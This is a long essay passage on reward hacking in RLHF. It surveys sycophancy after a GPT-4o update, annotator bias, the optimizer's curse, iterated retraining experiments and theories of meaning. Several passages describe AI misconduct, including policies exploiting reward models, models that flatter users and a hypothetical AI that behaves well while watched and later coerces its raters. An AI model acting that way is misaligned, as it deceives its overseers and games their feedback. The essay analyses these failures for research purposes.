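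In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic for a large number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but tests on a small number of users had indicated that they liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the user tests and released the update.

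Users' ratings were a labelled preference that differed from what users would have wanted on reflection. OpenAI came close to saying this in its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It is unclear how much the ratings were to blame, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its assessment early.

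### How much do people prefer agreement?

More recent work suggests that annotators' taste for agreement is weaker than this story implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to judge, in three sets of human comparisons, whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. They then measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

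Much of this preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved it. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The margin seems to depend heavily on who labels the data and what instructions they are given.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. If a user correctly says she has found the bug in her program, an annotator is right to prefer the answer that confirms it. A reward model trained on many such pairs may then score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. The labels are fine, but the reward model has learned a correlate, as it does with length, so some sycophancy that looks like a label gap may be a model gap.

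Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased labels should lead to a sycophantic policy. They consider a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user. Their measure of annotators' bias is

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

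averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, then agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when $B$ is above zero. Mild optimization will then make the policy more sycophantic on that prompt.

The average is over log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose annotators favour the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there endorses something dangerous. Then $B$ is about −0.1, and the reward model will on average score the correcting answer higher.

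To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

They conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and isn't a failure of reward modelling. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured reward models' scores, and attributing those scores to the annotators' preferences depends on the assumption of unlimited data. A reward model that had wrongly generalised from cases where agreement was deserved would produce the same 30–40%. The experiment does show that the bias exists before optimization and predicts which way optimization will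 push.

### Yudkowsky's argument about perfect learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes a more general argument about labels in point 20 of his "List of Lethalities". Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss it at length in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*.

Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Because the errors follow a pattern, a model that includes the pattern predicts ratings better than a model of what people want. The better a reward model learns to predict ratings, the more reliably it will give high scores to whatever makes raters err. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people who give them.

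Tyre asked why a reward model with a small, predictable bias should be catastrophic, rather than just losing some value where it is wrong. Wentworth agreed that an error is harmless if it is small everywhere, but said that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. His example was a day at a theme park where queues took up 95% of his time but only about 30% of his memory of it. Tyre wasn't convinced that only wild errors matter. When he was 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and drifted towards light, easy books. The measure didn't break down in any unusual way, but he still got little of what he cared about. If Tyre is right, even a modest bias, such as one towards length, can do real damage once a policy optimizes for it.

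Tyre also suggested that a system given a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations might learn a concept of happiness that is fuzzy but right on everything that matters. Wentworth thought an AI would probably form such a concept even without labels. He worried about which concept training would make it pursue, because training rewards good ratings wherever they differ from real happiness. Sharma's experiment with the Claude 2 reward model shows something similar on a small scale. The network could pick out more truthful answers when prompted to, but its normal scores didn't fully reflect that ability.

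Tyre's last main objection was that training would penalise the catastrophic acts themselves. A system that forces its raters to press "thumbs up" in a simulation would get a terrible rating. Wentworth answered that a system with an accurate model of its own training would behave well in the simulation, because the real raters are watching, and then coerce the real raters once it could. Tyre replied that simple aversions, such as not hurting people, might take hold early in training, before the system could model its raters in such detail. They didn't fully settle this. Tyre came to think the argument was a good guess about superintelligent systems, but he put limited weight on any such guess. They agreed that the problem would mostly disappear if raters knew everything.

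In the comments, two readers disagreed about a related point in the mathematics. One treated a reward as true value plus an error. If true value has the heavier tail, meaning that extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, then selecting hard for reward still finds outcomes of great value. The other rejected this division. He argued that a badly wrong reward is a separate function that happens to correlate with true value on familiar cases and is almost unrelated to it elsewhere. The first replied that if people trained the reward to approximate true value, the correlation comes from features in the data and is not a coincidence.

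Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on perfect learning and perfect maximization, and current reward models are far from either. They mispredict annotators often enough that a given exploit may not come from annotators' errors at all. His argument is more useful as a warning about the usual remedies, because a developer could fix every error and remove every false correlate in a reward model and still have one that rewards whatever fools people.

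### Nonsense with high scores

A defender of the attack view can accept most of this but argue that it explains the wrong failures. Biases towards length and agreement are real but mild in the labels. Longer answers have an advantage of a few points, and the strongest features in Sharma's data have an effect of about 6%. A policy that exploits these biases writes padded or flattering answers that people can still read and often find useful.

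*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) argues that the familiar kinds of reward hacking exploit superficial features of meaningful text, whereas reward models can also give high scores to text that means nothing. It cites earlier work in which adding the word "Solution", or a single colon, to an answer led language models acting as judges to score it highly regardless of its quality. A colon barely changes how long or agreeable an answer is, and it is hard to see how people's comparisons would have taught a model to value one so much. Bukharin's team found high-scoring answers that only repeated the prompt, and these are hard to explain for the same reason. A reward model may well have learned to favour length, but that doesn't explain why it would score nonsense above a sensible answer of the same length.

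## The view that the fault lies in the optimization or the shortage of feedback

Some researchers think the main problem lies outside the reward model. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that an agent whose only aim is a high grade will search for mistakes in any grader, whatever it grades, so the fault lies in building such an agent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated Gleave in two forum threads, thinks a reward model's mistakes do little harm as long as people keep correcting them. His main concern is how much human feedback this takes.

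### The optimizer's curse

Turner and Baker consider an AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. They assume that training has gone perfectly, meaning that the actor wants only to find the plan with the highest grade. A plan can get a high grade because it would produce many diamonds or because the grader overrates it, and this actor has no reason to care which.

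The more plans the actor considers, the more error is likely to inflate the grade of the top-graded plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero.

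The table below extends the example to more options. In the last two columns, the options' true values also vary, by as much as the errors do.

| Number of options | Highest estimate if all are worth 0 | Highest estimate if true values vary | True value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

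When the options differ in true value, having more of them increases both the disappointment and the true value of the chosen one. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 is still far better than picking at random. The curse alone can explain why a reward model's score rises faster than quality, but not why quality eventually falls. Quality falls only if higher scores go with lower quality somewhere near the top of the range, for instance because nearly all the highest-scoring answers are exploits.

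Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more. If one answer is far better than the rest, errors seldom change which one is chosen. Errors presumably matter more late in training, when most of a policy's answers are decent and similar.

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy: mark down estimates using prior knowledge of the options and the errors. In the table's last two columns, halving every estimate would remove the disappointment, but the chooser would still pick the same option. Turner and Baker object that the remedy requires the prior knowledge to be right, and that a search over a vast space of plans would find any flaws in that knowledge.

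They grant that the curse is usually mild. A researcher choosing between three projects who happens to be grumpy while considering one of them may choose wrongly, but probably not disastrously. They worry instead about an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest grade.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

To illustrate the problem, Turner and Baker describe a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. They call the first version of the son value-child and the second evaluation-child.

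At first the two children act alike. But as evaluation-child gets smarter, he works out that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve being near the teacher. He starts to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, because it wouldn't involve working hard.

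The mother has the same idea of hard work in both cases, so a wrong concept can't explain the difference. In a follow-up essay, Turner compares this with an ordinary difference in values, between a diamond fanatic who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that pursued evaluations of diamonds would not. He thinks small errors in what an agent values can be fairly harmless, but making it value grades is not.

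Turner and Baker also think that simple goals are no safer than complex ones. They expect a superintelligent actor to exploit its grader even when the goal is to pet dogs, move a single strawberry or play tic-tac-toe. Gleave's team made an exception for tic-tac-toe, but playing perfectly within the rules is much easier than judging every real-world plan that might appear to lead to a win.

In one of Turner and Baker's examples, an agent has a human-like concept of a diamond and rates each plan by how strongly the predicted outcome activates that concept. If it searches all plans for the strongest activation, it will tend to find one that produces few diamonds but many objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do. This can happen even if the agent's concept is as good as a person's. If Turner and Baker are right, a strong enough search will find exploits in both good and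 bad concepts, so finding an exploit is little evidence about which kind a reward model has.

A common reply is that judging a plan is easier than devising one, so graders should keep ahead of actors. Turner and Baker answer that this advantage disappears if the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

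A reader pointed out that some graders can't be fooled, such as one that gives a score of one to a single exact sequence of actions and zero to everything else. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim. He now says that nobody knows how to build an agent that searches over all real-world plans and chooses one that does what its designers wanted but that they could not have specified themselves.

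### From agents that pursue grades to ordinary training

Turner and Baker say they do not object to using a grader in training, such as training an agent to care about diamonds. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processes in a network led to high scores, but this needn't give the network the goal of scoring highly. The policy that kept writing "galactic" into its stories, for example, need not have been pursuing a grade.

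By its authors' account, then, the argument does not cover ordinary reward-model training, but part of it still applies. Best-of-n sampling makes the choice shown in the table above, and reinforcement learning also selects for high estimates, whatever the policy's goals.

Turner admits in the follow-up essay that value-child could also be fooled if someone who wanted him to slack off controlled what he saw. Value-child is safer only because he doesn't search for misleading inputs himself. A reward model doesn't search for them either, but during training it is like a child with a hostile teacher, because the training algorithm keeps favouring answers that the reward model overrates.

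The argument is less severe when applied to ordinary training. With a KL penalty, ordinary training searches only a small range of answers, so the quality of the grader matters a lot. Luo's team trained their robot successfully on the simulator's records, and programs that check mathematical answers remain reliable through long training. Both cases have simple goals and accurate graders, and ordinary training did not defeat those graders. The full argument would apply to a policy that had learned to pursue grades for their own sake. Recent reports of models reasoning about their graders make such a policy easier to imagine.

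Even if developers avoid building such an agent, what the reward model has learned still matters. The mother in the parable chooses her son's values directly, which Turner and Baker admit is unrealistic. A developer has to instil values through scores. If the reward model rewards length over completeness, training may produce a policy that sincerely "cares" about length, even though no one has fooled the grader.

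### Correcting exploits as they appear

Greenblatt replies to Gleave that developers often run RLHF in several rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model on them before continuing. If the policy has found an exploit, it will show up among these answers. Annotators will mark it down, and the new reward model will stop rewarding it, although that model may have other weaknesses.

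When Gleave restated this argument to check his understanding, he added that enough rounds would produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt said he wasn't claiming that. On his account, the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the current policy's answers, and only until the next update. Each update makes it safe to optimize a bit further.

Having annotators compare the policy's new outputs works for either explanation of the model gap. If the reward model has learned length instead of completeness, the policy will start to write padded summaries. Annotators will reject these, which supplies the comparisons that were too rare in the original data.

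In Greenblatt's view, an easily exploited reward model simply needs more human feedback, so he called the problem poor sample efficiency. He thought sample efficiency was already good enough in practice and was improving as models grew, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it further. He also expected such failures to be benign, because a policy that exploits its reward model would just be less useful and developers would run into the problem early.

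Gleave mostly agreed that, for ordinary RLHF with repeated updates, the problem is sample efficiency. At worst, he wrote, the policy would bounce from one adversarial example to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought correcting the reward model might take an enormous amount of feedback. The amount might grow linearly if the reward model generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually, in which case developers might as well have people score the policy directly.

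Gleave saw no reason to expect good generalisation. Researchers had spent years training networks on adversarial inputs, and the networks were still vulnerable. The second thread was under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attack on KataGo. By then, both the attackers and KataGo's developer had tried to fix the weakness, but it remained.

Gleave's team warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that feedback could be too slow as well as too scarce, because a policy might exploit the reward model faster than people could correct it. Gleave expected this to become more likely as developers moved from bringing out skills a model already has to teaching it new ones. That would take many more training steps, and collecting fresh human data throughout would be too expensive. Greenblatt doubted that RLHF would have to teach new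 skills. He argued that predicting human writing well enough probably requires a model to be smarter than the writers, so bringing out its existing abilities might be enough for superhuman performance.

They also disagreed about methods that dispense with the reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Greenblatt thought this should entirely remove Gleave's concern about ordinary RLHF. Gleave suspected that reward hacking would still happen, even without an explicit reward model.

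Gleave's other worry was that an exploit might have lasting effects. If training rewards bad behaviour for a while, it may strengthen some part of the policy that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part, or might only make it better at fooling the training process. As a safeguard, he suggested that developers train the policy, collect feedback on its answers, correct the reward model, then return the policy to its last checkpoint and repeat the training. The policy they keep would then never have learned from the faulty scores. Gleave expected this to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF.

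### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues had earlier proposed a formula for repeated updates, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the first systematic test of such updates in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They replaced the annotators with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

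In each of the experiment's four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose one answer from each pair. The team trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They set the KL penalty very low ($\beta = 0.0001$), so it did little to prevent overoptimization. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

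In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, with the policy reset to its starting point each round, the gold score stayed positive at large KL divergences, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. This gave later reward models more data, which by itself reduces overoptimization. But reward models trained on only the newest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also did much better than the first round. So it evidently helped that the new comparisons came from policies that had already been trained against a reward model, as one would expect from Greenblatt's argument.

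Gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. The team also compared the full distributions of reward-model scores and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

Results depended heavily on where the policy started each round, and resetting it to the original model worked best. When the team continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its answers less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of answers to learn from. A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. This improved steadily but could not recover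 the worst runs.

These results support Gleave's idea of rolling the policy back, since resetting it to the original model is an extreme rollback. They are also evidence against Greenblatt's claim that RLHF handles exploits well, because correcting the reward model was not enough to repair a policy that had already overoptimized. But the test was harsher than the setting Greenblatt assumed, which had frequent updates and a useful KL penalty. These policies trained for thousands of steps between updates with almost no penalty. The larger reward models did better than the smaller ones, which fits his expectation that scale helps, although both are tiny by current standards.

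Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated updates would ever settle down. Let $\phi$ stand for a reward model's parameters and $D(\phi)$ for the data produced by a policy trained against it. The process has settled when

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. In words, retraining the reward model on the answers of a policy that has optimized against it leaves it unchanged. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining will approach such a point quickly, but only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different answer the best one. The policy may still settle down in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule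 out the endless bouncing that Gleave described.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

In this experiment, the gold model's choices were correct by definition, but real annotators make mistakes. Greenblatt argues that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model, but he acknowledges that it does need annotators the policy can't fool. Repeated updates can shrink the model gap but not the label gap, and ordinary RLHF can widen the label gap, as it did when policies learned to pass off wrong answers as right.

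The disagreement Gleave found most interesting was about tasks too complex for people to judge. Researchers hope to handle these with *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people evaluate answers, for instance by debating each other. Greenblatt thought his argument would cover most such methods. Gleave thought the argument would fail there because it relies on a person recognising and correcting the exploit. If the person can't judge the answer, there may be no correction, and the AI systems meant to help may be exploitable themselves.

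Gleave also gave what he saw as the best argument for Greenblatt's side. Scalable oversight already has to deal with people who often say "I don't know". A model could learn to imitate a person's judgement where the person has one and to answer "I don't know" otherwise, including on adversarial inputs. The oversight procedure would then work through the uncertain cases. The model would only need to detect that an input is suspicious, which is probably easier than judging it correctly. But Gleave's impression was that detecting adversarial inputs was still far from solved.

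## When a wrong score is a slip and when it shows a different concept

If we call a reward model's high score for nonsense a mistake, we assume that the score represents how much people would like the answer. If it instead represents something else the model learned to respond to, such as length or a confident tone, the high score may be correct. Two people can agree on every score a model gives and still disagree about what the scores represent. Philosophers of mind faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to explain how a brain state can be wrong about what caused it.

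### Flies, pellets and the disjunction problem

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move. Most of them are flies, but it will also snap at an air-gun pellet. Perhaps the frog's brain state when it snaps means "fly", and the pellet fooled it. Or perhaps the state means "fly or pellet", and the frog made no error.

On the simplest account of meaning, a mental state means whatever causes it. Errors are then impossible, because anything that triggers the state is part of what it means. The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated the best-known version of this difficulty, the *disjunction problem*, in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. If a fox in poor light can trigger the same state as a dog, why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog or fox"?

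Counting only what causes a state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, may not settle what the state means. Fodor objected that the state might then mean "dog in good light". Even if it means "dog" in good light, it could still mean "dog or fox" in fog. People rely on much the same idea when they call a reward model roughly right because it does well on ordinary answers. But the more complete summary is usually also the longer one, so ordinary answers don't show whether the model rewards completeness or length.

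### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer, published in 1987 and revised in 1990, was that some causes of a state depend on others. The philosopher Robert Cummins explains the idea in *Covariance II* with the example of someone who mistakes shrews for mice. Shrews trigger her "mouse" state only because they look like mice. If mice stopped triggering it, shrews would stop too, but mice would still trigger it if she learned to recognise shrews. Because the dependence runs only one way, the state means "mouse", and she makes an error when a shrew triggers it. If the state meant "mouse or shrew", neither animal's effect would depend on the other's.

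Fodor added that the dependence has to hold now, not just in the state's history. A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

Fodor was writing about minds, so applying his theory to reward models goes beyond his claims. Suppose a nonsense answer full of phrases common in careful answers scores highly only because careful answers do, and a developer could train the reward model to reject it without lowering the careful answers' scores. By Fodor's standard, the nonsense answer's high score is then a slip. Now suppose complete summaries score highly only because they are long, and long, empty ones would keep their high scores whatever happened to the scores of complete ones. The score then means "long", and a padded summary's high score is correct. Robometer, the reward model for robots, gave almost the same score to opening the right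 drawer and opening the wrong one. Neither score seems to depend on the other, so Robometer's score presumably means "opened a drawer".

Cummins's main objection is that the result depends on which link in the causal chain one imagines breaking. Mice and shrews both trigger the state by looking mousy. If the mousy look stops triggering the state, neither animal triggers it. If shrews stop looking mousy, mice still trigger it, as Fodor needs. But if a disease disfigures all the mice and they stop looking mousy, shrews still trigger it, which is the opposite of what he needs. Fodor gets a one-way dependence only by breaking the chain in a different place for each animal.

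Whether the nonsense answer's high score looks like a slip would also depend on how a developer corrects it. If she trains the reward model to reject that one answer, careful answers may keep their scores, and the error looks like a slip. If she removes the effect of careful-sounding phrases, careful answers may lose points too, and the model seems to have been rewarding the phrases all along. This matters less for a diagnosis than for a theory of meaning, because a developer can try both changes and report what each one did.

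The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection to Fodor's theory. An electrode in the right place could trigger a person's "dog" state whether or not dogs do, so its effect does not depend on theirs. A nonsense string found by a powerful search might act on a reward model in the same way. The string might keep its high score even if good answers lost theirs, and Fodor's theory would then not count that score as a slip.

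His theory works better for nonsense that resembles good answers. In image recognition, at least some nonsense does. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels classifiers had given to meaningless images. The experimenters suggested that the classifiers capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is.

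### What the state was selected for

Other philosophers explain meaning by function. If a state survived in frogs because it helped them catch food, its function is to detect food, and it fails in that function when a pellet triggers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys many versions of this idea.

Fodor objects in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection can't favor one of two things over the other if they always occur together. If the flies around a pond are the only small black dots there, frogs that snap at dots eat just as well as frogs that snap at flies. Fodor had already made this objection in 1990, and Lawrence Shapiro replied in *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992) that a state solves a problem of survival only under certain descriptions, so the description matters to evolutionary theory.

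Philosophers who accept the appeal to selection still disagree about what the frog's visual state means. Karen Neander argues that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's eye can't detect nutrition and so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Ruth Millikan argues that it means "frog food", because the state helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made an error on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

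Neander's and Millikan's theories disagree in the same way if we extend them to a reward model that responds only to length. A high score for a padded summary is correct by Neander's standard, because length is what the model can detect, but wrong by Millikan's, because the model's scores were useful only when they matched what people liked.

Fodor does accept that selection has a definite aim when someone selects with a purpose. In his example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, not roots. A reward model's developers are in Granny's position. They want the model to predict which answers people prefer, so a high score for nonsense is an error by their standard, whatever happens inside the network.

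But the developers' purpose doesn't determine what the network learned. It may have learned to score length when they wanted it to score completeness. Similarly, Granny may end up with big-rooted zinnias without ever wanting big roots, and if buyers start to prefer small roots, she will have the wrong flowers. The developers' purpose can also be ambiguous. A persuasive wrong answer that would fool annotators should get a low score if the model is meant to follow the preference the developers intended, but a high score if it is meant to follow the preference in the annotators' labels.

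A score is an error only relative to the reward model's purpose, which developers can state. Whether the error is a slip or shows that the network learned a different concept is an empirical question.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task so simple that they could write down exactly what a classifier had learned. They took two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier receives a point's coordinates and has to tell which sphere the point is on. The right concept is distance from the centre.

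One of their networks always draws its boundary as an ellipsoid, a sphere that may be stretched or squashed along each axis:

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2 = 1$$

Here the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes, and the $\alpha_i$ are numbers the network learns. If the sum is below 1, the network assigns the point to the inner sphere.

A point that lies exactly on an axis tests whether the classifier gets that axis right. On the inner sphere, the point has $z_i^2 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is $\alpha_i$, which must not exceed 1. On the outer sphere, $z_i^2 = 1.69$, so $\alpha_i$ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The classifier is perfect only if all 500 values of $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1.

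After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million random points from each sphere. Yet 325 of its 500 numbers were outside the correct range. (One figure caption in the paper gives 394.)

The network could be so accurate because a random point spreads its squared length fairly evenly over the 500 axes, so the errors in the numbers mostly cancel out. In an extreme case, half the numbers are 0.3 and half are 1.3. Every number is wrong, but their average is 0.8, so the sum is about 0.8 for a typical inner point and 1.35 for a typical outer one, both on the correct side of 1. By the normal approximation that Gilmer's team uses, this classifier would misjudge about two inner points in a billion.

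An attacker could still easily fool the classifier. A typical inner point has half of its squared length on the axes with the number 1.3. If the attacker moves the point along the sphere until that share passes 70%, the sum exceeds 1 and the classifier misclassifies the point. This takes a step of about 0.2, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.4 apart. Distances were similar in the real experiments, where a deeper network that had also made no errors on 20 million points had an error, on average, within 0.18 of a random inner point.

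The ellipsoid classifier is "nearly right" in its error rate, since it almost never errs on random points. It also has the "wrong concept", because its boundary was far from a sphere even before anyone attacked it. The error rate matters most if inputs are random, but the rule the classifier applies matters more if an optimizer chooses them, as happens when a policy trains against a reward model.

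The network could learn the right concept, since all 500 numbers were correct when Gilmer's team trained it on an unlimited supply of new points. But lower loss did not mean a better concept. When they started the network from a perfect boundary and kept training it, its average loss fell while its worst errors grew, and after 1,000 steps an attack could succeed again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a different method that learns to separate the spheres almost perfectly from a modest amount of data, even under attack. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, remarks that a person wouldn't need a million points to notice that they all lie at one of two distances.

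Gilmer's team also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task, whatever it has learned. If a classifier misjudges a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making the classifier ten thousand times as accurate only doubles the distance. A classifier with the right concept and a few stray errors would therefore also have errors close to most points. If reward models are similar, finding an exploit close to an ordinary answer is poor evidence that the model learned the wrong concept.

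Real data may be quite different, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that this kind of geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, partly because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer's team constructed a hypothetical set of errors for handwritten digits that covered 1% of images but lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Geometry did not force those errors to be so close, so what the network had learned probably matters too.

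### Four tests

Patterns among exploits can help show whether a model has the wrong concept, which the existence of exploits alone doesn't settle. A wrong concept should produce errors that follow a short rule, such as "longer is better", while slips should look unrelated. Developers can check this by working out a rule from some exploits and using it to predict others, as Luo's team did when they predicted in which arrangement their robot would stack the decoy cube more often. The rule has to be short enough for a person to use. The spheres classifier's errors follow an exact formula, but it contains 500 learned numbers, which is too many. KataGo is the best example for the attack view, but on this test its weakness looks more like a concept error because it follows a short rule: KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring.

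Developers can also test whether the exploited feature predicts annotators' choices on ordinary answers. If the reward model learned a false correlate of quality, the feature should predict those choices at least a little, whereas a stray weakness need not. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers are vulnerable partly because they use real patterns that people can't see. But a feature can help predict people's choices without being part of what they want. Buckner compares such features to lens flares, which the camera produces but which can still carry information about the scene.

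A third test is whether separately trained models share the error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that an image designed to fool one classifier often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. If the errors were like bugs in hastily written programs, different classifiers would be unlikely to share them. Reward models that learned the same correlate from similar comparisons should likewise share exploits. But reward models built on the same language model may also inherit a weakness from it, so comparing reward models with different base models is most informative. If they share an error that disappears when the annotators change, the fault is probably in the labels.

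Finally, developers can correct some exploits and check which ones the next policy uses. If the exploits came from one wrong concept and the correction changed it, other exploits with the same cause should disappear too, even kinds that were not in the new data. If they were separate slips, the correction should prevent only similar exploits. When a correction doesn't carry over, the exploits may have been separate slips, or the correction may have left a wrong concept intact. Baldo's team faced this ambiguity when they retrained their counselling reward model. The new exploits can help distinguish the two explanations. If padded summaries give way to long lists of examples, the reward model probably still rewards length.

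The predictions in the table follow from the arguments for each view, though the views' defenders have mostly not stated them in this form. The last column draws on Turner and Baker's parable of evaluation-child, whose exploits get stranger as he gets smarter, and on Greenblatt's argument about repeated feedback.

| Test | A roughly right model is under attack | The model learned the wrong preference | The fault is in the optimization or feedback |
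|---|---|---|---|
| Do the errors follow a short rule? | No, they look unrelated | Yes, and the rule predicts new exploits | Perhaps under mild search, but less so as search gets stronger |
| Does the exploited feature predict preference on ordinary data? | Barely or not at all | Yes, at least a little | Perhaps under mild search, but less so as search gets stronger |
| Do separately trained models share the error? | Seldom | Often, if their comparisons are similar | All have exploits, but not necessarily the same ones |
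| Does a correction carry over to new kinds of exploit? | Only to close relatives | Yes, if it changes the concept; otherwise the old rule produces new exploits | Well enough for the current policy if feedback is frequent, but not against unlimited search |

These tests can give conflicting results. The spheres classifier's errors follow no short rule, which suggests slips. But each coordinate it uses carries real information about distance, and training on unlimited data corrected all 500 numbers together, which suggests a wrong concept that training could repair. Gilmer's team also found that, at a given error rate, the distance to the nearest error was similar across three different networks, but didn't report whether the networks made errors on the same points.

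A single reward model could also have a length bias that looks like a wrong concept on every test and a weakness for gibberish that looks like a slip on all of them. It therefore makes more sense to apply the tests to each kind of exploit than to the reward model as a whole.

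## What the curves of overoptimization can tell apart

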